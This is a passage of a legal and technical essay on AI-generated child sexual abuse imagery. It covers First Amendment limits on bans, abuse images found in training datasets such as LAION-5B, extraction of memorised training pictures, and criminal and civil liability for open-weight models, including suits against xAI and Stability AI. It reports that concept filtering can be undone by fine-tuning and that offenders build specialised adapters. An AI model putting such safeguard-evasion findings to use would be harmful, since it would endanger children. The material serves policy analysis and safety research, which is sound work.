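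No further appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The government ordinarily had until 23 November to petition the Supreme Court, but a justice can extend that deadline by up to 60 days. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on a blog about AI litigation, says the case is likely to reach the Court. Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, want the justices to revisit the subject. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI producing such images at scale, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, asks the Court to clarify the law. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, had already asked the justices in March 2026 to review Eddie Seaton's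 conviction. That case concerns a hand-drawn cartoon, so it would be a poor test of how far realistic AI images have changed the problem.

### From the picture to the file

If the government cannot punish a man for keeping an obscene AI picture at home, it seems odd that it could punish him for keeping the software that made the picture. The four rejected arguments are even weaker when applied to a model file. For example, an offender who wants to show a child a picture must first use the model to generate one. The model also produces landscapes, book covers and much other speech that the First Amendment fully protects. A federal ban on possessing any model capable of producing abuse images would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

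A narrower ban might still be constitutional. A right to keep something does not necessarily include a right to the means of getting it. The Supreme Court has let Congress ban the import of obscene films, even for private use. The production charge against Anderegg also still stands. Congress could therefore defend a ban on specialised generators as a ban on tools for committing a crime, like its ban on plates for forging banknotes.

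The comparison with forgery works only if what the tool makes is illegal. A generator built for sexual images of imaginary children might produce some that are not obscene, which *Free Speech Coalition* protects. The British offence would be hard to defend in an American court because it covers indecent pseudo-photographs, which need not be obscene. Congress would have to define the forbidden output more narrowly than Parliament did.

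The argument from *Anderegg* fails altogether for some specialised models, such as an adapter built to depict a particular child. Its output resembles the morphed images that the Supreme Court did not rule on in 2002. Appeals courts have since upheld convictions for possessing such images, as the Second Circuit did in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011). The picture harms a real child even if nobody touched her to make it. Courts have not tested whether the same reasoning covers an adapter that has not yet produced anything, but a legislature would at least have a real child to protect.

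The other exception is a model trained on photographs of actual abuse. Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar, suggested in 2024 that Congress could write a law narrowly targeting these models. The abstract of her paper at Lawfare goes further and states that the government may ban a computer-generated abuse image if the model's training data included real abuse imagery. That claim is an inference from *Ferber*, and the Supreme Court has not held it. The question did not arise in *Anderegg* because the government conceded that it could not link the images to any actual child.

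Judge Lee's separate opinion gives a reason for the exception. He noted that researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major training dataset, and suggested that a market for AI-generated images might increase demand for real ones to train on. If so, *Osborne*'s reasoning about markets would apply again. The suggestion is persuasive for an offender who seeks out abuse photographs to train an adapter, but much less so for a company that collected billions of pictures from the web without knowing that some were illegal, since nobody abused a child to supply it. Treating both the same would also remove the protection from every sexual image of an imaginary child that the model produced, because of a few hundred pictures among billions.

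### Whether weights are speech

A developer might argue that the First Amendment protects the weights themselves. This argument goes back to the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export encryption software, which included publishing it online. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained a mathematician from publishing his source code, but the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

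That reason does not apply well to weights. People write source code and read it to learn how a program works, but nobody writes weights, and even specialists learn little by reading them. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study can more plausibly claim to be communicating something than an offender who sells an adapter.

The law can regulate a file even if the file counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine publisher had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government would make the same argument about model weights that can generate illegal content.

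A ban on generators would differ from the DVD case because the law would identify a forbidden generator by what its pictures show, whereas the DVD program did the same thing whatever the film was about. A court might therefore treat the ban as a restriction on content, which the government can rarely justify. The developer could also rely on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The justices protected those materials, which are not themselves speech, because of what publishers did with them.

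This argument seems better than the one about code because it does not depend on whether anyone can read weights. It is also more limited, since it helps the owner of a general model, because nearly everything people make with it is lawful, but does little for the owner of a tool that produces only images the First Amendment does not protect.

### The case against waiting for an image

The facts alleged in *Anderegg* can support either side. Meta noticed Anderegg because he sent pictures to a minor, so the ordinary law on conduct gave police a reason to search his home and gave prosecutors three charges that survived. But the minor had already received the pictures by then. If Anderegg had kept them to himself, no platform would have had anything to report.

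Private generation also makes a ban on possessing images easy to avoid. Someone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can delete a picture and generate it again later, so the police may find no images when they search. Each new picture is a further offence of making or producing one, but prosecutors have to prove that he generated it. A law that covers the specialised model would let them charge him over the model itself, which he has to keep to generate the pictures again.

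The volume of material is another reason for acting earlier. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026) says that the American clearing house for child exploitation received about 36.2 million reports in 2023, of which roughly 4,700 were flagged as involving generative AI. That was about one in 7,700, but it is a poor guide to 2026 because the Internet Watch Foundation's counts have risen steeply since then. Even a small share can waste police time, because officers may search for a child who does not exist. Judge Lee also cited a warning that offenders can make photographs of real abuse look computer-generated.

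Even with a ban on tools, police would need some other reason to search a private laptop, because a specialised model is as hard to discover there as a picture. The ban is more useful against sellers, who have to advertise to strangers and can supply thousands of people with one file. The case for punishing supply is therefore considerably stronger than the case for punishing possession. In the United States, punishing supply also avoids the part of *Stanley* that concerns the home.

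### Charges that remain in the United States

Even without a federal offence aimed at generators, an American who makes or shares a specialised model may be guilty of several others:

- If he trained it on photographs of real abuse, he had to possess them, and *Osborne* allows the government to punish that even in his own home. He could also face a charge of receiving them.
- If he generated obscene images to test the model, he produced them. Under section 1466A, production carries between five and twenty years in prison.
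- If the test images showed an identifiable child, he could be guilty of possessing child pornography, and of a further offence if he distributed them.
- If he gave the model to someone in order to help that person produce illegal images, and the person did so, he could be guilty of aiding the crime. An agreement between them could support a conspiracy charge.
- If he advertised the model with sample images, or promised buyers illegal pictures along with it, he might break the law against promoting such material. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *United States v. Williams* (2008).

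Aiding a crime is the most natural charge against a seller, but it requires proof that the seller meant to help and that a buyer committed the offence. Posting a file on a public forum makes both harder to prove, particularly if the buyers are anonymous. Texas prosecutors can also use the state's act on systems built solely for such purposes, though it provides for civil penalties, not prison.

The person who is hardest to prosecute under federal law is someone who trains an adapter on lawful pictures, generates nothing that police can find and has not yet shared the adapter. In Britain he would commit an offence once section 72 is in force, if he made the adapter to produce abuse images. An American prosecutor could try to charge him with attempting to produce obscene images, but would have to show that he had taken a substantial step towards producing them. Training an adapter for that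 purpose might count as a substantial step.

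## What training on abuse images leaves in a model

Congress might be able to defend in court a law against models trained on photographs of real abuse, but such a law could reach well beyond offenders' own adapters. Companies and universities that collect pictures from the web in bulk have sometimes unknowingly collected abuse images and trained models on them. Whether such a model contains any of those images is a question of fact, and depends largely on how often each image appeared in the training data and how many other images there were.

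### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, is a list of links to billions of pictures on the web, with their captions. The list does not include the pictures, so anyone training a model on it has to download them. People had said for some time that a few of the links led to abuse images, but nobody had measured how many, partly because the law does not let researchers search for such material.

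The first count came from Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes that serve as fingerprints for known abuse images. Thiel's team picked out entries in the training data that seemed likely to be illegal and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and compares its fingerprint with the known ones. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully look at them. It also used software to find likely abuse images that were not yet on any list, and sent those links to the Centre. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's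 *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images themselves.

Thiel's team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. Some were copies of the same picture. The true number was probably higher, because about 30 per cent of the links the team checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed it was two to five times what he had found.

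LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it that week and published a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the entries with 16.2 million hashes from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, but the bound applies only to images that those organisations already knew about. LAION also relied on exact hashes, which miss pictures that have been resized or cropped. And a link that was dead in 2023 may well have worked when Stability AI trained its model, so dead links matter as much as live ones for working out what the model learned from.

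People who had downloaded the pictures were in a fairly clear legal position, because each abuse image was an ordinary file on their disks. The Stanford report concluded that holding such a copy "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". It was much more cautious about the models, and suggested that the abuse images probably had some influence on their output, but not necessarily a drastic one, since the models could already combine what they had learned about children with what they had learned about sex.

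### Contamination since 2023

Suspected abuse images have also been found in datasets other than LAION-5B. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* described a research collection of more than 700,000 pictures, available online since 2019. The Centre found nearly 680 images in it that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful pictures of minors, including more than 120 images of identified victims. That is about one picture in a thousand, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B. More than 250 academic works had cited the collection, used it, or used a detector trained on it.

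Training a model on illegal images does not by itself make it capable of producing them. The detector was built to recognise nudity so that websites could remove it. It was trained on abuse images, but a detector of this kind only labels images and cannot generate them.

In 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 1.5 million reports marked as involving generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* attributes 1.1 million of them, nearly three quarters, to Amazon, which was scanning web data for known abuse images before training its models. Journalists and politicians mistook the early figures for a surge in AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traced the confusion to a single "Generative AI" box on the reporting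 form, which companies ticked both for old photographs in training datasets and for pictures that a model had produced.

In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of its 1,098,047 matches as abuse images. The company retracted the other 99.60 per cent, which were false positives. It had deliberately set its software to report doubtful matches.

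In more than 12,000 of the remaining reports from 2025, other companies had found suspected abuse images in training data. More than 7,000 reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI abuse images. About 175,000 concerned users who had uploaded files to AI tools to make, alter or otherwise work with such material. In another 133,000, NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse images, about an eighth of the headline figure.

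Amazon's scan shows that the web still contains abuse images. Amazon says it checked billions of items, so the confirmed images made up at most about two in a million. It removed every match before training, so its models did not learn from those pictures, though a scan for known images would miss new ones. Few other developers have published comparable figures. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on abuse images.

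### How much room there is in the weights

The file sizes in the *Getty* case gave fewer than five bits of weights for each picture in LAION-5B. Other ways of counting give more. If one counts only the 2.32 billion pictures with English captions, the 3.44-gigabyte file has about a byte and a half for each. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe a version of Stable Diffusion with 890 million weights and 160 million training images. At four bytes per weight, that comes to

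890 million × 4 ÷ 160 million ≈ 22 bytes per image.

Twenty-two bytes will hold about four words of English, while a compressed photograph of 50 kilobytes needs more than two thousand times as much.

The file has room for only a few pictures, but these could include the abuse images. At 50 kilobytes each, all 3,226 suspected pictures would fill about 160 megabytes, less than 5 per cent of the file. A better reason than file size to doubt that they are there is that a general model usually memorises a picture only if it appears many times in the training data.

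An adapter, by contrast, can have enough room to store its training images. If someone trains a 20-megabyte adapter on 40 holiday photographs, it has 500 kilobytes for each, ten times what a compressed copy would take, and it trains on every photograph many times. It may still learn only a general style or a face, but neither the size of the file nor the number of pictures prevents it from storing the photographs themselves. The same is true of an adapter that an offender has trained on a small collection of abuse images.

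### Getting training pictures back out

Researchers test what a model has memorised by trying to extract training data from it. Nasr and colleagues counted a training picture as extracted if a method could get a near-copy of it from the model without starting with the picture.

The team looked for the 350,000 pictures that had the most duplicates in Stable Diffusion's training data. It gave the model each picture's caption 500 times, with different starting noise, and so generated 175 million images. Different noise normally leads to different pictures. If at least ten of the 500 came out almost the same, the researchers suspected that the model was reproducing something it had stored, and compared the result with the training data. They confirmed 94 near-copies by a numerical measure of distance and found 13 more by eye. (The paper gives the total as 109, although those figures add up to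 107.)

One of the prompts was just the name of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, and the model returned a nearly identical copy of her portrait from Wikipedia. As with the lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the prompt was too short to have supplied the content, so the content must have come from the weights. By contrast, a request for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a recognisable picture of him that did not closely match any in the training data.

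The researchers repeated the experiment with Imagen, a Google model with two billion weights, and with small models they had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures.

| Model | Pictures the researchers tried to recover | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | The 350,000 with the most duplicates | 109 (as the paper counts them) |
| Stable Diffusion | The 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
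| Imagen | The 1,000 with the most duplicates | 23 |
| Imagen | The 500 most unusual | 3 |
| 16 small models | Any in the CIFAR-10 training set | 1,280, or about 2.5 per cent of the set |

The pictures that Stable Diffusion reproduced had mostly appeared at least 100 times in its training data. This is partly because heavily duplicated pictures were chosen for testing, but the failure with the 10,000 unusual ones also suggests that repetition matters. Repetition is not always necessary, however. Imagen reproduced three pictures that had appeared only once, possibly because it had more weights and had trained for longer on fewer images.

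A picture can also leave a trace too faint for the model to reproduce the picture. With the small models, Nasr and colleagues could often tell whether a given picture was in the training set by measuring how well the model removed noise from it. They correctly identified 71 per cent of training pictures while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. Such a trace could help a prosecutor prove what somebody trained a model on, but it is hard to call it an image, since the test works only for someone who already has the picture.

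*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to recover training pictures from fine-tuned models that people had posted online. It also notes that some defences work only during image generation, so they do not protect against someone who has the full weights. How models memorise pictures is still disputed, though a court need not resolve that question if a model plainly reproduces a photograph it was trained on. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) emphasises the numbers that represent the prompt. It cites both a paper that traces memorised pictures to particular neurons and one whose title denies that memorisation is local.

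No one appears to have published an extraction experiment with abuse images, and most researchers could not lawfully attempt one. Nasr and colleagues recovered about one in 3,200 of the most duplicated ordinary pictures. As a rough estimate, at that rate Stable Diffusion would have memorised about one of the 3,226 suspected abuse images. The real number could easily be zero, because most of those images were probably not in the dataset 100 times. It could also be higher, because the experiment missed pictures that the model reproduces only occasionally, and abuse images tend to circulate in many copies. Fewer than half of the images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique.

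This evidence does not support the strongest claims about contaminated models. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, argues that a model trained or fine-tuned on abuse images effectively holds duplicates of them. That may be true of a model an offender has fine-tuned on a small collection, which is the case Gupta discusses most closely. For a general model, the claim is too broad, because only a few of the training pictures are duplicated in this way. Gupta also thinks that such weights probably fall outside the American definition of a visual depiction and wants Congress to change the definition, but he does not discuss its clause about data "capable of conversion".

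### Capability without illegal training data

A model can draw a horse on the moon even if its training data included no such picture. It has learned what horses look like from some photographs and what the moon looks like from others, and the prompt leads it to use both each time it removes noise from the image. This ability, called compositional generation, makes image models useful. It also explains how a model can produce abuse images without having trained on any.

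Removing every abuse image from LAION-5B would not have made Stable Diffusion safe, because the early versions also learned from pictures of children and a great deal of explicit material, and Thiel describes them as very good at combining concepts. So nobody can infer from a model's output alone that its developer used abuse images. If Congress banned models trained on real abuse, prosecutors would need other evidence, such as the training files, the developer's records or a near-copy of a known photograph.

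Child safety organisations have therefore asked developers to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and several large companies have promised to do so. This is called data filtering and happens before training, whereas unlearning changes a finished model. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well filtering works. They could not lawfully or ethically use abuse images, so they measured how easily a model could produce a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses.

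The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children. The best found 94 per cent, which would still leave millions in a dataset of billions, and it wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the substitute harder to produce, but at most 12 requests were enough for a 95 per cent chance of success. Needing 12 requests corresponds to a success rate of about one in five for each request. Filtering also made the children in the pictures look at least six years older. Further training on pictures of children removed most of the protection.

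Filtering also had side effects. When prompted with the word "mother", the filtered models produced older-looking women, and one of them had more trouble drawing playgrounds. An earlier team removed all pictures of people from its training data and then could not get its model to draw a person. That approach would prevent abuse images but make the model useless for most illustrators.

Testing a substitute concept gives only limited evidence. Some of the training pictures probably showed children in glasses, so the models may not have had to combine the two ideas. On the other hand, Creţu and colleagues used fairly small datasets, and they expect filtering to work less well on the much larger ones that companies use, where it would miss more pictures of children.

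They also simulated a perfect filter by testing a version of Stable Diffusion on a cartoon creature that first appeared after the model was finished, so no picture of it could have been in the training data. The model could not draw the creature from any description they tried, but it could after fine-tuning. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps its weights to itself and none when it releases them. That seems right for a determined offender, but it understates the benefit for everyone else. Before a filtered open-weight model could produce abuse images, someone would have to alter it, and doing so for that purpose would fall under the British tool offence.

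No public evidence shows whether the early versions of Stable Diffusion memorised any of the abuse images they were trained on. On the view that weights can contain images, the answer determines whether the model file is illegal. It matters much less on the other views, as a comparison of three kinds of model shows.

| Model | Weights can contain images | Weights hold learned patterns | Weights are a tool | Punish only images and conduct |
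|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on abuse images and memorised one | The file contains that image, and an owner with the required knowledge is guilty of possessing it | The strict version finds no image in the file; a more moderate version accepts that it holds this one | The file is illegal if somebody made or adapted it to produce abuse images, whatever it has memorised | The owner may keep the model, but is guilty if he gets the picture out and keeps it |
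| Trained on abuse images but memorised none | The narrow version finds no image; the broad version counts everything the model can generate | The file contains no image | The training data are evidence of the maker's purpose, but do not settle it | The owner may keep the model; anyone who knowingly collected the training images is guilty of possessing those |
| Never trained on abuse images but able to produce them | The narrow version finds no image; the broad version makes the file illegal | The file contains no image | A general model is lawful to own, though EU law may require safeguards from its provider; an adapter made for abuse images is illegal in Britain once section 72 is in force | The owner is guilty only if he makes, keeps or shares an illegal image, or harms a child |

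## Who is liable when weights are released openly

When a company runs an image model on its own servers, it trains the model, sets its limits and handles every request. If it releases the weights, other people can take over those jobs without ever dealing with one another. The Canadian company in the earlier example offers its general image model on its website. A man in Leeds trains an adapter for it on photographs of a neighbour's daughter so that he can produce abuse images of her. He uploads the adapter to a model-sharing site under an innocent name, and a stranger in Bremen downloads the model and the adapter and generates the images.

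The stranger has clearly committed a crime. It is harder to say who else has, because criminal liability depends mostly on what people knew and intended, and the company with the most control over the model's abilities knows the least about how people used it. If all four were in England and section 72 were in force, their positions would be roughly as follows.

| Who | What they usually know | What they control | Offence most likely to reach them |
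|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That some unknown users will misuse the model | The training data, the safeguards and the decision to release | Assisting crime, in an extreme case |
| Person who specialises the model | His own purpose and the pictures he used | The adapter, until he shares it | Making and supplying a CSA image-generator |
| Site that hosts the adapter | The file's name and description, and any complaints about it | Whether the file stays on the site | Possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator, unless exempt |
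| Person who downloads it | What he wants it for | What he asks the model to produce | Making and possessing abuse images, and possessing the generator |

### The developer

A British company in the Canadian company's position would fall outside the image-generator offence, because it made its model for general use. A more realistic risk is section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which covers someone who does an act capable of assisting an offence, believing that the offence will be committed and that the act will assist it, even if they don't want it committed. Managers who follow the news surely believe that somebody will make abuse images with their model. They could defend themselves by proving that they acted reasonably, and a court might also require them to have believed that a more specific offence would be committed.

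American law is more lenient. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that gun makers aided trafficking by supplying dealers while knowing that some sold to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because knowing that some customers will break the law is different from setting out to help them.

Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues studied the same problem in German law in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026). Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars separately analysed scenarios written by computer scientists, then settled their differences in joint sessions. In the basic scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general model and deliberately generates realistic abuse images. The developer used state-of-the-art safeguards in training but cannot see or stop what the user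 does. The team then varied eleven features of the scenario, such as the model's purpose, its safeguards and how the developer published it.

The user was the main offender throughout. The developer could be guilty of aiding the user, but only if the developer acted intentionally. Under German law, recognising a risk and accepting it counts as intent. Companies cannot commit crimes in Germany, so the charge would fall on the person legally responsible for the company, not on its engineers. A student who publishes a model alone has no one else to bear that responsibility, and so may be more exposed than an engineer at a large firm.

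Safeguards made the most difference. If state-of-the-art measures reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, a charge of aiding is unlikely to succeed. If the developer used no safeguards, or outdated ones, a court could infer that it accepted the risk. The model's purpose mattered less, since the team reached the same answer for a general model and for one meant to illustrate furniture catalogues. However, listing nudity among a model's uses gives prosecutors some evidence of intent, and making a model to generate abuse images gives them sufficient evidence.

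The type of image can determine whether the user commits a crime that the developer could be aiding. Germany does not punish a user who generates a drawing or cartoon of abuse without intending to spread it. But the developer cannot tell which users intend to spread the images, so limiting a model to cartoons does not remove the risk of aiding a crime.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues are less convincing about terms of use. They argue that a clause forbidding abuse images does not protect the developer and may even show that the developer foresaw the risk and accepted it. The clause does show foresight, but it is poor evidence of acceptance unless the developer included it only for appearance and did nothing else to prevent such images.

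Their rule on timing is also demanding. Safeguards have to be state of the art when the user gets access, which for downloadable weights means when they are downloaded. A model released in 2024 and downloaded in 2027 would have to meet the 2027 standard. The developer can replace or withdraw the copy on its own website, but not copies elsewhere, and many academic archives are designed so that nobody can alter what they hold. Intent normally has to exist when a person acts, so if a researcher deposited a well-protected model years ago, a prosecutor would have to argue that leaving it there was a further crime.

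The team recommends that researchers use cleaner training data, staged releases and archives that allow removal. It also advises providers generally to host their models instead of offering downloads. Hosting gives providers more knowledge of misuse, and therefore more duties, but it also lets them stop the misuse.

If someone else modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the crime. This would partly protect the Canadian company, but it had no safeguards, so a prosecutor could argue that the stranger in Bremen would have generated the illegal content without the adapter. Being in Canada would not protect the company, since German prosecutors can pursue these offences even when foreigners commit them abroad.

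All this is the opinion of a few experts, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal case against an AI provider. As a warning, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used the service to reach abuse material. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

### The person who specialises the model

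The man in Leeds knows what he made and why, so his liability is fairly clear. In England he will be guilty of making and supplying a generator once section 72 is in force. In Germany his purpose would show that he meant to help later users.

The practical problems are finding the maker of a model and proving what he made it for. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark web forum that offered 202 specialised models in December 2025, some with the likenesses of known victims, child actors or young athletes. Offenders have also given away adapters trained on pictures of a woman, now in her twenties, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. Such files sometimes retain captions or file names from training, which could help a prosecutor show the maker's purpose.

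Several people may alter a model before it produces anything illegal. Suppose one person specialises the Canadian model for adult pornography, and another later adapts that version for abuse images. In England, only the second person has made a CSA image-generator. In Germany, a prosecutor could at least use the first person's choice of subject, and any lack of safeguards, as evidence that he accepted that someone might adapt it for abuse images.

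### The site that hosts the file

Once the man in Leeds has uploaded his adapter, the model-sharing site is best placed to stop it spreading. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* exempts internet services from the generator offence in three situations, and defines those services broadly enough to include such a site:

- **Transmission.** A provider may carry a user's data if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the content. Brief automatic copies are covered if they serve only to carry the data.
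- **Caching.** A provider may keep temporary automatic copies to speed up later deliveries, if it leaves them unaltered and respects any conditions on access. It must promptly remove or block a copy on learning that the original has gone offline or that a court or authority has ordered its removal.
- **Hosting.** A provider may store a user's file if it did not know, when the user provided it, that the file was or contained a CSA image-generator, and if it promptly removes or blocks the file once it knows. The user must not be acting under the provider's authority or control.

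The hosting exemption is more generous than the general defence of ignorance, which fails if the defendant had cause to suspect the truth. A host that suspects but does not know is still exempt.

Scanning uploads mostly does not put a site's exemption at risk, even though the site learns more than one that never looks. The exemption depends on whether the site knows about the particular file, and awareness that some users upload illegal adapters does not count. An automatic alert probably does not count either, at least where most alerts are false, as Amazon's were. When a moderator checks the file and recognises what it is, the site does know, but it can keep its exemption by promptly blocking the file.

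The site must have been ignorant "when the information was provided". A site that identifies an adapter during the upload probably meets this condition, because software cannot examine a file until the user has provided it. A prosecutor might argue, however, that the site already knew what the file was while it was being uploaded.

Sites that leave their own alerts unread are at greater risk of liability, because English judges often treat people who deliberately ignore the obvious as knowing it. Even so, a site that never scans will seldom know that it hosts illegal content, so a cautious lawyer has some reason to advise against scanning. The EU's Digital Services Act deals with this by providing that hosts do not lose protection merely because they search for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Parliament could add a similar sentence to the British exemptions with little downside.

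The hosting exemption covers only storage. A site that also lets visitors run adapters on its computers could be charged with making the resulting pictures if it knew what they were. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think a site set up specifically to share abuse models might also count as a criminal trading platform in Germany, although the courts have not yet settled how far that fairly new offence extends.

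### The person who downloads it, and the part open models play

The stranger in Bremen chose the files and wrote the requests, so he cannot blame anyone else. He is also the hardest of the four to catch, because no company sees his requests.

The Internet Watch Foundation says open models are the "tool of choice" for offenders. Its analysts have seen members of some dark web forums warn one another that cloud services might identify them, and some forums ban people who try to use those services for abuse images. In 2025, the charity assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of the AI-generated videos it identified that year, 65 per cent fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos. AI material was still a fairly small share of the material its analysts handled.

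None of these figures shows how much of the material came from open models. The charity relies largely on what its analysts see in forums whose members value secrecy, and it expects to miss a good deal of private use. Other offenders clearly use hosted services. *Csam stories*, by Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, quotes a court filing in which xAI said that by July 2026 it had sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house that year and suspended 52,222 accounts. Hosted services can report offenders because they can watch their users. Someone running Stable Diffusion on a laptop generates no reports, so comparing the number of reports would make open models look safer than they are.

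### The lawsuits against xAI and Stability AI

Victims in the United States have sued two developers, one that hosts its model and one that releases weights. Three teenagers from Tennessee brought a proposed class action against xAI in a federal court in California on 16 March 2026. Their lawyers' *Class Action Complaint* (Lieff Cabraser, 2026) has thirteen counts, including producing, distributing and possessing child pornography, defective design, negligence and public nuisance. Under the federal law behind the pornography counts, a victim can claim $150,000 without proving the size of her loss.

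The possession count concerns images on xAI's servers. The plaintiffs allege that xAI's model, Grok, altered their photographs, and that xAI "possessed the resulting AI-generated CSAM on their servers" before sending it to customers. The opening of the complaint also describes a neural network "storing billions of files". That description would support the view that weights contain images, but it is far too strong as an account of how models work. The possession claim does not rely on it and does not need to, since a picture on a server is an ordinary file.

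They also say that the model, not the user, carries out each step that turns static into a picture. This matters because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test that protection. If a court regards Grok's pictures as xAI's own content rather than its users', the company will find it harder to rely on section 230.

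In July the plaintiffs' lawyers added two more victims and a second defendant, Stability AI. One of the new plaintiffs says that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at about eleven. The claim against Stability comes from the original three plaintiffs, who allege that the app used to make the images of them relied on Stability's tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). In March they had attributed the same harm to xAI, so both companies will probably dispute which model produced which images. The source of an image is easier to establish when a company has logs than when an app maker has downloaded the weights.

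The complaint against Stability concerns its choices before release. Lieff Cabraser says the company trained early models on a dataset known to contain abuse material, released them without adequate safeguards, and later removed stronger restrictions because users disliked them. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* quotes the allegation that misuse was foreseeable "unless appropriate model-level safeguards were implemented". The possession theory used against xAI is harder to apply to Stability, because pictures made on other people's computers never reach its servers. Negligence and defective design fit the facts better, because they depend on what Stability could have done while it still controlled the models.

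Some outside evidence supports the claim about restrictions. Michigan Public cites research by academics at several American universities, who found that Stable Diffusion 2, the more restricted version, was much less popular than the models before and after it. People also used a later version to make a higher proportion of sexual content. These findings do not prove why Stability changed course, or that the change led to the plaintiffs' images. The company says it has robust safeguards and that any suggestion it does not prioritise safety is "categorically wrong".

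A separate class action, filed against xAI in August, bears more directly on what weights contain. The lead plaintiff is a survivor whose abuse images have circulated since at least the early 2000s. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, she alleges that xAI trained Grok on them. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* adds that the company allegedly fed Grok's own abusive output back into training. She argues in part that xAI's terms let it train on whatever people post on X, its social network. Those terms show only that her images could have reached the training data.

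If she can prove it, the number of copies will matter, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. Police have sent hundreds of thousands of files from her case to the American clearing house. The court could make xAI disclose its training records, which would give outsiders better evidence than they have had about any commercial model.

No court appears to have ruled on whether any of these allegations is true. The first case-management conference in the August suit is set for 25 November, according to *Doe v. xAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post written by ChatGPT. Women who say Grok made sexual deepfakes of them have brought a related class action, and in September a judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

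xAI has also tried to pass the cost to a user. In July it sued a man accused of making abuse images with Grok, arguing that its terms of service oblige him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company. Masnick and colleagues find this brazen, given how Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had promoted Grok's ability to undress people. A developer of open weights could put a similar clause in its licence, but would rarely know whom to sue.

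### Whether developers should have duties at release

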